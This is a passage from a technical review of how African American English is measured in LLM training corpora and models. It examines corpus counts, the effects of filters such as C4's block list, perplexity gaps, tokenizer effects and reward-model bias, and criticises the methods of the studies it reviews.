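| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 176 million | 684,099 | 0.18% ± 0.09 | **0.389%** |
| FineWeb (sample) | 38 million | 10,470 | 0.03% ± 0.005 | 0.028% |

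The range in the paper's abstract, 0.007% to 0.18%, excludes FineWeb-Edu. The researchers treat that corpus as a baseline because educational pages could be expected to contain very little everyday language.

In 11 of the 13 rows, the last two columns agree apart from small rounding differences. In the other two, the share calculated from the counts is larger than the printed share: more than six times as large for Olmo-mix and about twice as large for RedPajama-v2. Dividing by the size of the whole corpus instead of the sample does not remove the mismatch, as it gives 0.01% and 0.003%.

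The paper's appendices describe how the researchers chose the files but do not explain the mismatch. Deas and colleagues' March 2025 preprint already had these figures for both corpora. Before publication, the researchers lowered the table's count for OpenWebText from 2,684 to 858 but left these two rows unchanged.

One possible explanation is that the researchers calculated a percentage for each sampled file and then averaged the percentages. The printed margins of error support this, since they are much wider than a simple random sample of documents would give. If the files with the most documents also had the highest share of AAE, an average over files would be lower than the share calculated from the counts. This could explain the discrepancy for RedPajama-v2. It is a less plausible explanation for Olmo-mix, whose narrow margin suggests that the files were much alike.

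The mismatch matters most for Olmo-mix, because the Allen Institute trained its first OLMo models on Dolma and OLMo 2 on Olmo-mix. Between the two corpora, the AAE share fell from 0.12% to 0.02% according to the printed percentages, but rose slightly, to 0.13%, according to the counts.

The figure for RedPajama, the lowest in the abstract's range, also looks doubtful. C4 is one of RedPajama's sources, yet the table lists 63,189 flagged documents for RedPajama and 280,604 for C4. Further filtering might explain some of the difference. The table also lists the same total, 968 million documents, for RedPajama and RefinedWeb, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

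The general finding is still reliable. Even with the higher figure for RedPajama-v2, the classifier flagged no more than about one document in 250 in any corpus. The comparison between the two versions of C4 is also sound, because the researchers classified both in full and the counts match the percentages. A ranking of the corpora by how much AAE they contain is much less reliable.

The share of flagged documents with high AAE scores also varies between corpora. For a separate experiment, Deas and colleagues took 235,490 texts with scores of at least 0.8 from RedPajama-v2. If these came from the same sample as the count, they make up about a third of the documents flagged in that corpus. In C4, only 0.4% of flagged documents score that high, and annotators confirmed AAE in fewer than a third of the flagged documents they read. Deas and colleagues attribute RedPajama-v2's high share to its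 light filtering. That is plausible, but light filtering would also leave in more of the keyword lists and pages of artists' names that the classifier mistakes for AAE.

Computer code causes similar errors. One file in Olmo-mix that consisted mostly of rows of hash marks and equals signs received an AAE score of 0.80, and a C++ file in the same corpus received 0.61. Adding code to a corpus could therefore raise its measured share of AAE even if the amount of AAE stayed the same.

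The 12 results are also not independent, because the corpora overlap. Dolma contains C4, for instance, and 17% of all the flagged documents also appear in at least one other corpus. A developer who combined several of these corpora to get more AAE would therefore gain less than the sum of their counts.

### Who wrote the flagged text

Counting texts does not distinguish a teenager's blog post from a company's imitation of one. Deas and colleagues argue that the quality of African American English text matters as well as the quantity. They define quality as how faithfully a text reflects native speakers' use of the language, and they examined it in several ways, mostly in the C4 corpus.

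Only about 5% of the flagged pages in C4 were from sites on a list of 99,015 popular websites, so most of the flagged text seems to come from obscure sites. Most of these matching pages were on entertainment sites, which carry material such as hip-hop lyrics. Many others were on technology sites, a category that includes social media and forums.

To estimate the amount of song lyrics in the flagged documents, the researchers removed capitalization and punctuation from them and from a large collection of hip-hop lyrics. They then marked each flagged document that shared at least one sequence of 8 to 13 tokens with the lyrics. With 8-token sequences, they marked 12% of the flagged documents in C4 and nearly 15% in C4 without its block list. Depending on the corpus, roughly 2% to 50% of flagged documents shared a 13-token sequence with a song.

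Deas and colleagues consider these figures underestimates, because the search misses censored words and variant spellings such as *goin*, and no collection of lyrics is complete. The figures could also be too high, because eight tokens may be only six or seven words, and an ordinary phrase of that length can appear in a song by chance. A 13-token match is stronger evidence that the text comes from a song.

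Hip-hop is part of Black culture, and its lyrics contain real AAE grammar, such as the double negative in *None of my cars ain't rented*. But songwriters write for performance, so a model whose AAE training data came mainly from lyrics would have had few examples of how an AAE speaker might ask about a tenancy agreement or a sick child.

The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. They believed that 70% of those texts, or about 36% of all the C4 texts with AAE features, had no human author. The remaining 15% or so looked like imitation by other people, and included forum posts and posts from corporate social media accounts, one of which told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below".

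Some of the 36 may have had human authors. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, annotators judged 21% of human-written AAE texts to be unnatural or probably not human. The later paper is also unclear about which texts were rated for native authorship. Its main text says annotators rated only texts they thought a person had written, which is inconsistent with the 70%. The written instructions apply the question to any text with AAE features, and the annotators probably followed them.

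About 42% of the C4 documents that the classifier flagged with scores of 0.5 or more contain AAE features. If native speakers wrote 49% of that 42%, only about a fifth of those flagged documents would be AAE written by AAE speakers, or around 12,000 of C4's 365 million documents. This estimate leaves out flagged documents with lower scores and any AAE that the classifier missed.

### Stereotypes

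The annotators also rated whether each text with AAE features portrayed the dialect or its speakers in a stereotypical or harmful way, and whether it would be appropriate for a language model to write. In C4, they rated 24.5% of these texts as stereotypical and 28.9% as inappropriate. Among the pages the block list had removed, the figures were 40.7% and 48.1%. The paper's abstract gives "more than 25%" for both problems in C4, which is true of inappropriate texts but slightly too high for stereotypical ones.

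The annotators hardly agreed on these questions. Cohen's kappa was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes, so on stereotypes they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Deas and colleagues expected low agreement because they had deliberately left both terms undefined to capture the annotators' own views. According to the preprint, each pair of annotators also had an average of only 13.7 texts in common, too few to measure agreement with any precision.

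The 24.5% is therefore best understood as the average reaction of three people, and three other AAE speakers might have given a very different figure. The difference between the kept and removed pages is somewhat more trustworthy because the same three people rated both, and it suggests that the block list removed some offensive material. However, the annotators judged only about half of the removed texts inappropriate, so the list also removed a lot of acceptable AAE.

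### Why a higher count can mean more caricature

Suppose one release of a corpus has 1,000 AAE documents per million, 500 by AAE speakers and 500 imitations. The next release has 400 by speakers and 900 imitations. An auditor who only counted AAE documents would report a 30% improvement, even though the number per million by AAE speakers fell by 20%.

The classifier may even give imitations higher scores than genuine dialect, because people who imitate a dialect tend to pack in its best-known words and spellings. The highest-scoring example that Deas and colleagues print (0.91) is an album review with the phrase *luda iz da tytest rhyma in da hystory of da word*. They present it as dense use of AAE, but it reads more like a parody. Spellings such as *hystory* and *tytest* do not reflect any difference in pronunciation, and the writer uses the same exaggerated style to mention having white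 friends.

Authenticity can be a problem even in serious sources. A FineWeb-Edu passage about herbal medicine, which begins *Duh wite root*, appears to be an interviewer's attempt to spell an older person's speech. The words may be the speaker's own, but the spelling reflects how someone else heard them.

Language models could make imitation AAE far more common. The pages in C4 date from before ChatGPT, so its machine-written AAE is probably spam or the output of simple templates. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to write in AAE, and a later crawl could pick up the result. To tell whether an increase comes from genuine AAE or caricature, auditors would need to repeat the native-speaker judgements for each release as well as the count.

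### The retention ratio and C4's block list

The shares in the table combine the effects of source material and filtering. The retention ratio isolates the filter by comparing the fraction of dialect documents that it keeps with the fraction of all documents that it keeps:

retention ratio = (dialect kept / dialect before) / (all kept / all before)

The ratio also equals the dialect's share of the corpus after filtering divided by its share before. A ratio of 1 means that filtering leaves that share unchanged, and a ratio below 1 means that filtering reduces it.

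C4 is the clearest case, because both the unfiltered and filtered versions are available. In Deas and colleagues' counts, 280,604 of 447,032 AAE documents (63%) remained after block-list filtering, compared with 365 million of 395 million documents overall (92%). The ratio of these retention rates is about 0.68, which means filtering reduced the AAE share of documents by about a third.

The same result looks worse when stated as removal rates, because the list removed AAE documents at nearly five times the overall rate (37% against 7.6%). But when a filter is strict, removal rates can make a large effect look small. If a filter removed 99% of all documents and 99.5% of AAE documents, the two rates would look almost the same, but the retention ratio would be 0.5, meaning the AAE share had halved. Modern pipelines discard most of what they collect, so the retention ratio is the more useful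 measure for them.

Ratios also multiply from one step to the next. Five filters in a row with a ratio of 0.9 each would give a combined ratio of 0.59. An auditor who tested each filter separately might accept all five, although together they would remove about two-fifths of the dialect's share.

Dodge and colleagues were the first to report the effect of C4's block list on AAE, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). They used the 2016 classifier to assign each document to its most likely category rather than try to work out who had written each page, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable. The block list had removed 42% of AAE documents, 32% of those in what the classifier calls Hispanic-aligned English, 6.2% of White-aligned documents and 7.2% of the rest. Since 97.8% of C4 was White-aligned, the removal rate for all documents must have been close to 6.2%, which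 gives AAE a retention ratio of about 0.62.

This is slightly lower than the 0.68 from the later counts. Deas and colleagues also included documents with AAE scores above 0.3 where another category was more likely. These documents may contain less of the vocabulary that the block list targets. In both audits, AAE makes up 0.07% of the filtered corpus.

The figure for Hispanic-aligned English is less certain. Blodgett and colleagues, who built the classifier, were unsure what its Hispanic and Asian categories captured and left both out of their linguistic analysis. "White-aligned" is also a very broad label, since it covers most ordinary English text, whoever wrote it.

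The actual loss of AAE from C4 was probably greater than either ratio suggests, because many documents flagged as AAE are not AAE, and the block list seems to have removed a smaller share of those. The annotators found AAE in a larger proportion of the removed pages than of the kept ones. If they had confirmed AAE in 40% of the kept documents and 60% of the removed ones, for example, the list would have kept only 53% of the genuine AAE, and the retention ratio would be 0.57.

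Deas and colleagues ran CGEdit on the flagged documents from both versions of C4 and found that every grammatical construction they measured was less frequent after filtering. This decline is within the flagged documents, so it is in addition to the fall in their number. The decline was uneven, and the dropped copula went from being the most common construction in the unfiltered version to being far less prominent in the filtered version. The researchers suggest that the block list may affect AAE speakers differently depending on region and social class. A simpler possibility is that dropped copulas and swearing both belong to informal writing, and that the list removed informal pages of every kind.

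FineWeb-Edu's developers used a newer type of filter, a classifier that scores educational value, to select its pages from FineWeb. Comparing the two corpora gives a rougher estimate of this filter's effect. The AAE share falls from 0.028% in FineWeb to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a retention ratio of about 0.03, but part of this drop must come from the removal of artist lists and other false detections. The FineWeb figure is also from a sample, and the two releases may not cover exactly the same crawls.

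### A test of 16 newer filters

Developers now rely more on trained classifiers than on block lists like C4's. Deas and colleagues tested 16 such filters, which screen text by language, toxicity or quality. Most of the quality filters score a page by how closely it resembles a reference collection such as Wikipedia or OpenWebText, and a few use a language model to rate it or were trained on such ratings. Several of the 16 were candidates that developers had tried while building a corpus. The researchers had to rebuild two others from published descriptions.

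Researchers ran 16 filters on the 235,490 texts from RedPajama-v2 with AAE scores of at least 0.8 and on an equal number with White-aligned scores of at least 0.8. Because the filters produce different kinds of output, such as probabilities and ratings, the researchers put them on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Thirteen of the filters, including the language filter and the toxicity filters, gave AAE texts a lower average score than White-aligned texts, although not every difference was statistically significant.

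Two of the three exceptions were filters that use Wikipedia as their model of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains almost no AAE. But it has many pages about musicians and their albums, so a list of rappers that the AAE classifier had flagged by mistake might score quite high on these filters.

That points to a weakness in the whole experiment. The researchers selected the AAE texts with the same threshold they had used for C4, where annotators confirmed AAE in fewer than a third of the selected documents. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" texts in the test were something else. They were also shorter than the standard texts and probably differed in subject. A low average score could be due to dialect, brevity or lists of search terms, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. A cleaner test would use pairs of texts with the same content in the two varieties.

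The comparison also concerns average scores, not removals. The effect of a given difference in averages depends heavily on the filter's threshold. Suppose that scores for standard texts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that scores for AAE texts follow the same curve with a mean of −0.2:

| Filter's threshold | Standard texts kept | AAE texts kept | Retention ratio |
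|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, removes the lowest 10% | 90% | 86% | 0.96 |
| Strict, keeps the highest 10% | 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |

The average scores differ by the same amount in both rows, but AAE loses 4% of its share under the lenient threshold and 31% under the strict one. The effect can even reverse. If AAE scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, the strict filter would keep 12.7% of AAE texts and 10% of standard texts, even though AAE texts score lower on average. To find out what the 16 filters do in practice, an auditor would have to run each one at the threshold developers use and count the pages it keeps.

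The paper's claim that 13 of the 16 filters are more likely to remove AAE therefore goes further than its data. Several of the filters were also trained on the same reference collections, so their results are not independent evidence. The result still gives developers a reason to check their own filters.

A second experiment compared AAE from three sources and included no standard English. It used 11,787 passages from recorded interviews, 10,000 hip-hop songs and 50,000 tweets. Of the 16 filters, 11 scored the interviews higher than the other two sources, and 12 scored tweets higher than lyrics. Length may also have affected these scores, since the songs were on average more than 20 times as long as the tweets. But most filters seemed to give higher scores to natural AAE speech, transcribed with conventional spelling, than to the more stylised AAE of songs and social media.

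Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may affect AAE's representation more than the choice of filter. Few transcripts of everyday AAE are available online, so even a filter that would keep them has few to keep. They also suggest that developers might not notice when a filter removes AAE, because developers often choose filters by how well the resulting models do on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. These tests take questions from sources such as academic exams and video captions and contain little or no AAE, so a filter that removed all of it could still produce the highest-scoring model.

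## Perplexity gaps between dialect and standard text

Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can measure how well it predicts each token of text that AAE speakers have already written, without creating a new test. The result means little by itself, because some texts are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to dialect. Researchers compare it with the result on standard text and call the difference the perplexity gap.

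### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

For a text of T tokens, the total loss is

L = −Σ ln p(token *i* | all tokens before it)

where the sum runs over every token in the text. The usual measures all come from this total:

average loss = L / T

perplexity = e^(L / T)

bits per byte = L / (B × ln 2)

Loss is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. Perplexity expresses average loss on a different scale. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have an average loss of about 3.0 nats and a perplexity of 20. B is the size of the text in bytes. An ordinary English letter takes one byte and most emojis take at least four.

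Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and this makes losses per token impossible to compare between families. Suppose two models read the same 400-byte passage:

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Perplexity | Total loss | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 300 | 1.08 |
| Model B | 80 | 3.5 | 33.1 | 280 | 1.01 |

Model B has a much higher perplexity, yet it gives the whole passage a higher probability. Its tokenizer uses longer tokens, and each one is harder to predict because it contains more text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a collection of texts for measuring prediction, recommends training all the models in a comparison with the same tokenizer. When that is impossible, as with models already released, it recommends using bits per byte.

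The same problem can arise when comparing one model's perplexity on two different texts. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) measured the perplexity of language models on English texts and on machine translations of them. Typical perplexity on the Khmer translations was 5% to 38% of that on the English originals, depending on the set of texts. This is probably because the models' tokenizers cut Khmer script into many small pieces, most of which are easy to predict from the pieces before them. The lower perplexity surely does not mean that the models are better at Khmer than at English.

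Dropping a copula can raise the average loss per word by a larger percentage than the total loss. Suppose a model's losses on the four words of *She is a teacher* are 4.0, 0.7, 1.3 and 6.0, and its losses on the African American English sentence *She a teacher* are 4.0, 4.0 and 6.0. The total rises from 12 to 14, or 17%, but the average rises from 3.0 to 4.7, or 56%, because the second sentence lacks the easy word "is". Total loss is therefore a fairer comparison than average loss when two texts have the same meaning, although most studies report averages.

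### How the choice of scale creates a trend

Suppose a laboratory releases two models in successive years, and the second predicts both varieties better than the first:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on standard text | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Loss on dialect text | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| **Difference in loss** | **0.6** | **0.6** |
| Perplexity on standard text | 20.1 | 12.2 |
| Perplexity on dialect text | 36.6 | 22.2 |
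| **Difference in perplexity** | **16.5** | **10.0** |
| **Dialect loss divided by standard loss** | **1.20** | **1.24** |

For the same two models, the gap between dialect and standard text shrinks by almost 40% when measured as a difference in perplexity, stays the same when measured as a difference in loss, and widens slightly when measured as a ratio of losses.

The difference in loss has the clearest meaning of the three measures. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities, so a gap of 0.6 nats means that the model gives a typical dialect token about 55% of the probability it gives a typical standard token. Both models in the table had this gap. The other two measures changed between the models only because the second model was better at English in general.

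### What tweets have shown

Several studies have used tweets that Blodgett and colleagues' classifier sorted into African American-aligned and white-aligned sets. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) ran DeepMind's Gopher models on both sets and found that the perplexity gap did not close as the models grew. The comparison was between models of different sizes, so it does not show how changing the training corpus would affect the gap.

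*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) compared 30 models and included the same kind of tweets, scored in bits per byte. It found that open models such as GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM predicted the tweets best, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate on all nine question-answering tests. OpenAI had tuned that model to follow instructions, which changes the probabilities it gives to ordinary text. A comparison between model generations should therefore use base models, the versions from before such tuning.

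Magnusson and colleagues later found an error in how HELM had loaded the tweets. Among other problems, it turned emojis into the codes computers use to store them, so one emoji could become a string of 16 letters, digits and slashes. If one set of tweets has more emojis than the other, the error changes the measured gap. *Paloma* fixed the error, so anyone comparing its scores with HELM's could mistake the effect of the fix for an improvement in the models.

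*Paloma* also shows that a larger model can have a lower average loss on AAE text than a smaller one and still be worse at predicting some of the words in it. Magnusson and colleagues compared two sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. The larger model had a lower perplexity on every kind of text they tested, yet the smaller one was better at predicting 32.1% of the distinct vocabulary items in the tweets, compared with 8.5% of those in pages from 100 large websites. Some of this difference is probably noise, because the set of tweets is less than a tenth the size of the set of pages. But among the items that the smaller model predicted better, its advantage appeared more often in the African American-aligned tweets (77.6% of cases) than in the white-aligned ones (71.3%).

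A single measurement can also mislead. Magnusson and colleagues trained one model on the RedPajama corpus, and the last version they saved was dramatically worse at predicting the tweets than earlier versions. They suggest that they saved it too soon after a brief disturbance in training. An auditor who had only that version might have blamed the corpus for the poor result.

Developers can run this kind of check while still designing a corpus. *Dolma* (2024), which describes the Allen Institute's corpus of the same name, includes perplexity on these tweets in its results from testing different ways to format forum conversations.

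### Why the two sets of tweets are hard to compare

The tweets with the highest African American scores also tend to be shorter, and short texts are harder to predict because they give a model little context. Magnusson and colleagues saw this effect in three collections of extremist posts, where perplexity was high for short separate posts and low for long threads. They concluded that the difference probably had little to do with what the posts were about.

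Spelling also affects the gap. Blodgett and colleagues found that 79.1% of the words at least twice as likely in the African American topic as outside it were missing from a dictionary of 627,685 words, compared with 58.2% of the equivalent white-aligned words. A model may have a high loss on *talmbout* because that spelling was rare in its training data, even if it predicts AAE grammar well. Since the classifier tends to miss AAE in ordinary spelling, the measured gap probably overstates how poorly models predict AAE as people usually write it.

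How a researcher prepares a text can affect its perplexity more than its content does. Magnusson and colleagues report that the same model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another, which contained large amounts of typesetting code for formulas.

Finally, a model may have seen the test text in training, which lowers its loss. For *Paloma*, Magnusson and colleagues removed any training document that shared a paragraph with the test texts, ignoring paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens to avoid chance matches. That threshold is sensible for web pages, but the check would have missed any tweet shorter than 13 tokens.

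### Perplexity by country

In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) tried to keep the subject of the text roughly constant. They collected English tweets from the areas around 927 airports in 130 countries and grouped them into more than 86,000 samples. Each sample had one tweet for each of the same 250 common words, such as *money*, *school* and *covid*, and averaged about 3,900 words.

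They then measured perplexity with three sizes each of OPT, Facebook's family of English-trained models, and BLOOM, a multilingual family from the BigScience project. To put the models on a common scale, they subtracted each model's mean perplexity and divided by its standard deviation. A negative score means the model predicted the tweets better than its average.

| Country | OPT 2.7B | BLOOM 3B |
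|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

The pattern was much the same in almost every model. Scores from the three sizes of OPT correlated with each other at 0.93 to 0.99, and OPT scores correlated with BLOOM scores in the high 0.80s, except for the smallest BLOOM model. A country's population and wealth did not predict its score, nor did the amount of international air travel through a city.

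Dunn and colleagues conclude that model size does little to change this skew. Their correlations support a narrower claim, that the models rank countries in a similar order, because standardising the scores removes the size of the differences. If a larger model halved the gap between every pair of countries, its standardised scores would be identical to the smaller model's. The raw losses are needed to tell whether the gaps are shrinking.

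The scores also measure more than dialect. BLOOM predicted English tweets from Argentina, Spain and Mongolia better than those from Australia, but it probably does not represent Mongolian English better than Australian English. Many people who tweet in English from Mongolia may be visitors or write for an international audience. Dunn and colleagues point out that high perplexity may reflect unfamiliar place names and local facts as well as unfamiliar grammar. A shared list of 250 words can only partly control for these factors.

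### Matched texts

Yang controlled for topic more strictly by using pairs of texts with the same meaning. The main set was a modified version of the ReDial benchmark, which has 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, each written in both Standard American English and African American English (AAE). Yang measured the loss of nine open base models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, ranging from 1 to 12 billion parameters.

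All nine models had a higher loss on the AAE versions. The gap averaged about 0.56 nats and ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, so the models gave a typical AAE token a little over half the probability of a typical standard one. Yang describes the gap as independent of model family and size. Models also solved fewer of the problems in AAE.

The gap does depend on the texts. Yang also reports the typical ratio between AAE and standard perplexity for three sets of pairs, using a larger group of models. The last column converts each ratio to nats by taking its logarithm:

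| Set of pairs | How the AAE and standard versions were paired | Perplexity ratio | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDial | AAE versions of standard benchmark problems | 1.65 | 0.50 |
| ParallelAAVE | AAE tweets, rewritten by people in standard English | 2.89 | 1.06 |
| MultiVALUE | Standard text, converted to AAE by a program's rules | 3.13 | 1.14 |

The gap on tweets is about twice the gap on ReDial. One likely reason is that the people who rewrote the tweets also tidied up abbreviations and spelling, so the pairs differ in formality as well as dialect. An auditor who tested one model on ReDial and its successor on tweets would conclude that the gap had doubled, even if the models were identical.

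MultiVALUE also has rule-based versions in other dialects. The ratio was 1.46 for Chicano English, 2.10 for Appalachian, 3.99 for Indian and 4.92 for Singaporean English. The Indian and Singaporean versions typically had fewer tokens than the originals, so the loss of easy words may have raised their averages, as it did for *She a teacher*. The program may also use dialect features more often than real speakers do. For these reasons, the ratios don't establish that models are worst at Singaporean English.

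### What matched pairs leave uncontrolled

Matched pairs largely remove differences in subject and reduce differences in length, but they do not guarantee that the dialect is natural. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) divides test sets into those that start from AAE and those that start from standard English. In the second group, which includes ReDial and MultiVALUE, the AAE comes from rules, a language model or speakers asked to rewrite a text, so it is not naturally occurring.

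Some converted text is not plausible AAE. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of bias in the models that developers use to score answers, includes samples in which "lines of credit" has become *lans of credit* and "upload" has become *uploat*. A model's higher loss on such text would partly reflect the misspellings. This effect could be large, since in Yang's controls, inserting random characters into the standard ReDial problems at a rate of 5% raised perplexity by a factor of 1.58, almost as much as switching to AAE did.

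Memorised text is a more serious concern for matched pairs than for tweets. The standard problems in ReDial come from seven public benchmarks, including GSM8K and HumanEval, which developers and researchers have discussed and copied online since 2021. The AAE versions are much newer. A model that had seen a standard problem in training would predict it unusually well, which would widen the gap for reasons unrelated to dialect. Yang also corrected grammar in some of the source problems, partly with GPT-5 mini. If the AAE versions were not corrected too, this would also favour the standard versions. New problems written in both varieties after the models' training data ended would avoid the memorisation concern.

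Even a perfect model might show a gap, because writers of a variety without a fixed spelling have more options at each word, which makes their next word harder for any reader to predict. No one knows how much of the 0.56 nats comes from this variation, so zero is not necessarily the right target. This matters less for comparisons over time. If auditors test successive models on the same texts and count the loss per text or per byte, the part of the gap caused by the texts stays constant, and any change comes from the models. The change is then easier to interpret than the gap itself, provided that the test texts have not entered a later training corpus.

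### Is the tokenizer to blame?

Tokenizers learn which strings to keep whole from a sample of text, so they tend to split uncommon spellings. *Building* may be one token while *buildin'* is three. Across the tokenizers Yang tested, AAE tweets used an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard versions. Many researchers suspect this splitting is why models do worse on dialect.

To test this, Yang fed the ReDial problems to nine instruction-tuned models one character at a time, so that both varieties were split in the same way. Entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token before that token is given, was higher on the AAE version in 93% of pairs, both with the normal tokenizer and with single characters. With single characters, the accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, about what chance would produce.

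The paper reports in its introduction that reading by character narrowed the gap in uncertainty about the input, but reports in its detailed results that it did not. Either way, most of the disparity remained, so how a model splits text when it reads a problem cannot be the main cause.

The tokenizer could still have caused the disparity during training. These models learned from text split by their normal tokenizers, and any disadvantage this created for AAE would remain in their parameters. Ruling this out would require training two models on the same corpus, one with ordinary tokens and one with characters.

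### Does AAE text change a model differently?

During training, each document changes a model's parameters slightly. The gradient is the list of these changes for one document. Researchers can compare two gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Yang calculated gradients for the nine base models without training them and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

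The gradients for the AAE and standard English versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. If a model learned only from meaning, the two versions would have nearly the same gradient. Yang concludes that AAE content is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard English content.

The measurement is informative, but that conclusion does not follow from it. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients, not how much a model learns from them. A model trained to predict words has to learn how AAE is written as well as what a problem is about, so a text in AAE should produce a gradient in a different direction. The "unrelated" problems also came from the same benchmark and shared its style, which would have made their gradients more alike.

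Yang's controls suggest that the measure responds mostly to surface form. Writing a standard problem in alternating capitals reduced the similarity to 0.29, lower than for AAE, but the typical perplexity per token was slightly below that of the original texts. Text can therefore have a very different gradient without having higher perplexity. To find out whether models learn less from AAE, a researcher would have to train them on it.

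### Reward models

After pretraining, many developers use a reward model, a program that scores answers, to train a language model to give answers people prefer. If reward models gave AAE lower scores, this stage could widen a gap that began in pretraining. Yang tested ten reward models on the ReDial problems with the correct answers attached. Only the dialect of the problem varied, so a reward model unaffected by dialect would score both versions the same.

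Eight of the ten reward models showed a statistically significant preference. Five gave higher scores when the problem was in standard English and three when it was in AAE. On average, the models scored standard English higher for programming and AAE higher for logic and planning, and showed no clear preference for mathematics. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation for any subject.

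In a second experiment, Yang used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever and scored single tokens as answers. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as *lil*, scored higher on average than tokens found only in the standard texts, such as *Calculate*. This is weak evidence of a bias toward dialect because the two lists also differ in meaning, and *Calculate* would be an odd answer in any variety.

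The first experiment also has a limitation. Developers usually train reward models to compare answers to the same question, so a difference between scores for different questions may not affect the language model. A more relevant test would keep the question fixed and vary the dialect of the answer.

Yang found differences between AAE and standard text at every step of development examined, and concludes that each step adds to the disadvantage for AAE. But Yang trained no models, so the study cannot show which step caused the differences or whether they add up. Yang also measured loss only on small models, and the companies behind the largest commercial models do not release the details needed for such measurements.

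### Why good prediction need not mean understanding

A low average loss mostly reflects how well a model predicts common words. Magnusson and colleagues report that in one Pythia model, 5% of the vocabulary accounted for about half of the total loss on web pages. A model could improve its average on AAE text by getting better at predicting "the" and "to" without learning anything about habitual "be".

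A model's ability to predict AAE tweets also does not reliably indicate success at other tasks. Magnusson and colleagues ranked six models by their perplexity on the tweets and by their results on each of eight standard tests. The correlations between the rankings ran from −0.72 to 0.60, depending on the test. With only six models, even the strongest correlation could easily be due to chance, and the tests were not in AAE.

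A model can predict some AAE sentences well but misinterpret them. With stress on *been*, *She been married* means that she married long ago and is still married. Because the words are all familiar, a model might predict them fairly well and still infer that her marriage is over. In their earlier study, which hid phrases in AAE text, Deas and colleagues found that models had trouble with features of this kind, which look the same as standard English but differ slightly in meaning.

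The same study found that models had higher perplexity on AAE than on matched standard text, with the largest gaps for verb phrases. Yet the models seemed to interpret habitual *be*, double negation and *ain't* correctly.

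## Testing whether models understand and write dialect

Researchers give models tasks in African American English (AAE), such as solving a problem, identifying the dialect or continuing a text, because prediction loss cannot show whether a model would help someone who writes to it in AAE. These tasks require different abilities, and a model can gain one without the others.

### Understanding, identifying and writing

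Understanding a dialect means working out what a text in it says, for example by translating it into the standard variety. Identifying a dialect means recognising which variety a text is in. Writing a dialect means producing text that its speakers would accept as natural. Language models do some of these tasks better than others, just as people who move to Glasgow usually learn to follow their neighbours' speech long before they can imitate it.

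Yang trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of nine small models just before they answered a ReDial problem. The classifier could tell AAE problems from standard ones at least 99% of the time. The activations therefore contained the information that a problem was in AAE, yet the models solved fewer AAE problems than standard ones.

Writing is harder to test, because a model that rarely writes AAE may be unable to or may only default to the standard. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* has evidence on both possibilities. The researchers took 17,479 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' AAE collection, had Gemini 3 Flash translate them into Standard American English, and split each version into a beginning and a continuation. They then measured how well six open models predicted each continuation. All six gave the standard continuation a lower perplexity, even after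 an AAE beginning. Part of this gap may come from the test itself, because a language model wrote the standard continuations and such text is probably easy for other models to predict.

The researchers then changed the models' behaviour without training them. They computed the average difference between a model's activations on AAE and on standard text, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model ran. In a multiple-choice test, models given an AAE beginning then picked the AAE continuation 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Three AAE speakers on the research team also compared texts the models wrote with and without the change, not knowing which was which. They judged the text written with the change to be the better dialect match in 73% of cases, and the other text in 10%. The models could evidently write more convincing AAE than they did by default, so a low rate of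 AAE in a model's output is weak evidence that it cannot write the dialect.

The multiple-choice rates also vary considerably between samples. Gemma 3 picked the AAE continuation 63.4% of the time in the main experiment and 42.9% on the 2,000 pairs set aside for testing the change. Chance variation in a sample of that size is only about two points either way. The researchers warn against comparing the two figures. Someone who tested this year's model on one sample and next year's on the other could report a 20-point loss or gain even if the model had not changed.

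### Competence and prejudice

A model may understand a dialect perfectly and still associate its speakers with negative traits. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) measured such associations in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* by adapting the matched-guise technique, in which psychologists play listeners recordings in different dialects and ask what the speakers are like. The researchers gave language models a prompt such as "A person who says" followed by a tweet and the word "is", and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as *lazy* when the tweet was in AAE and when it was in standard English.

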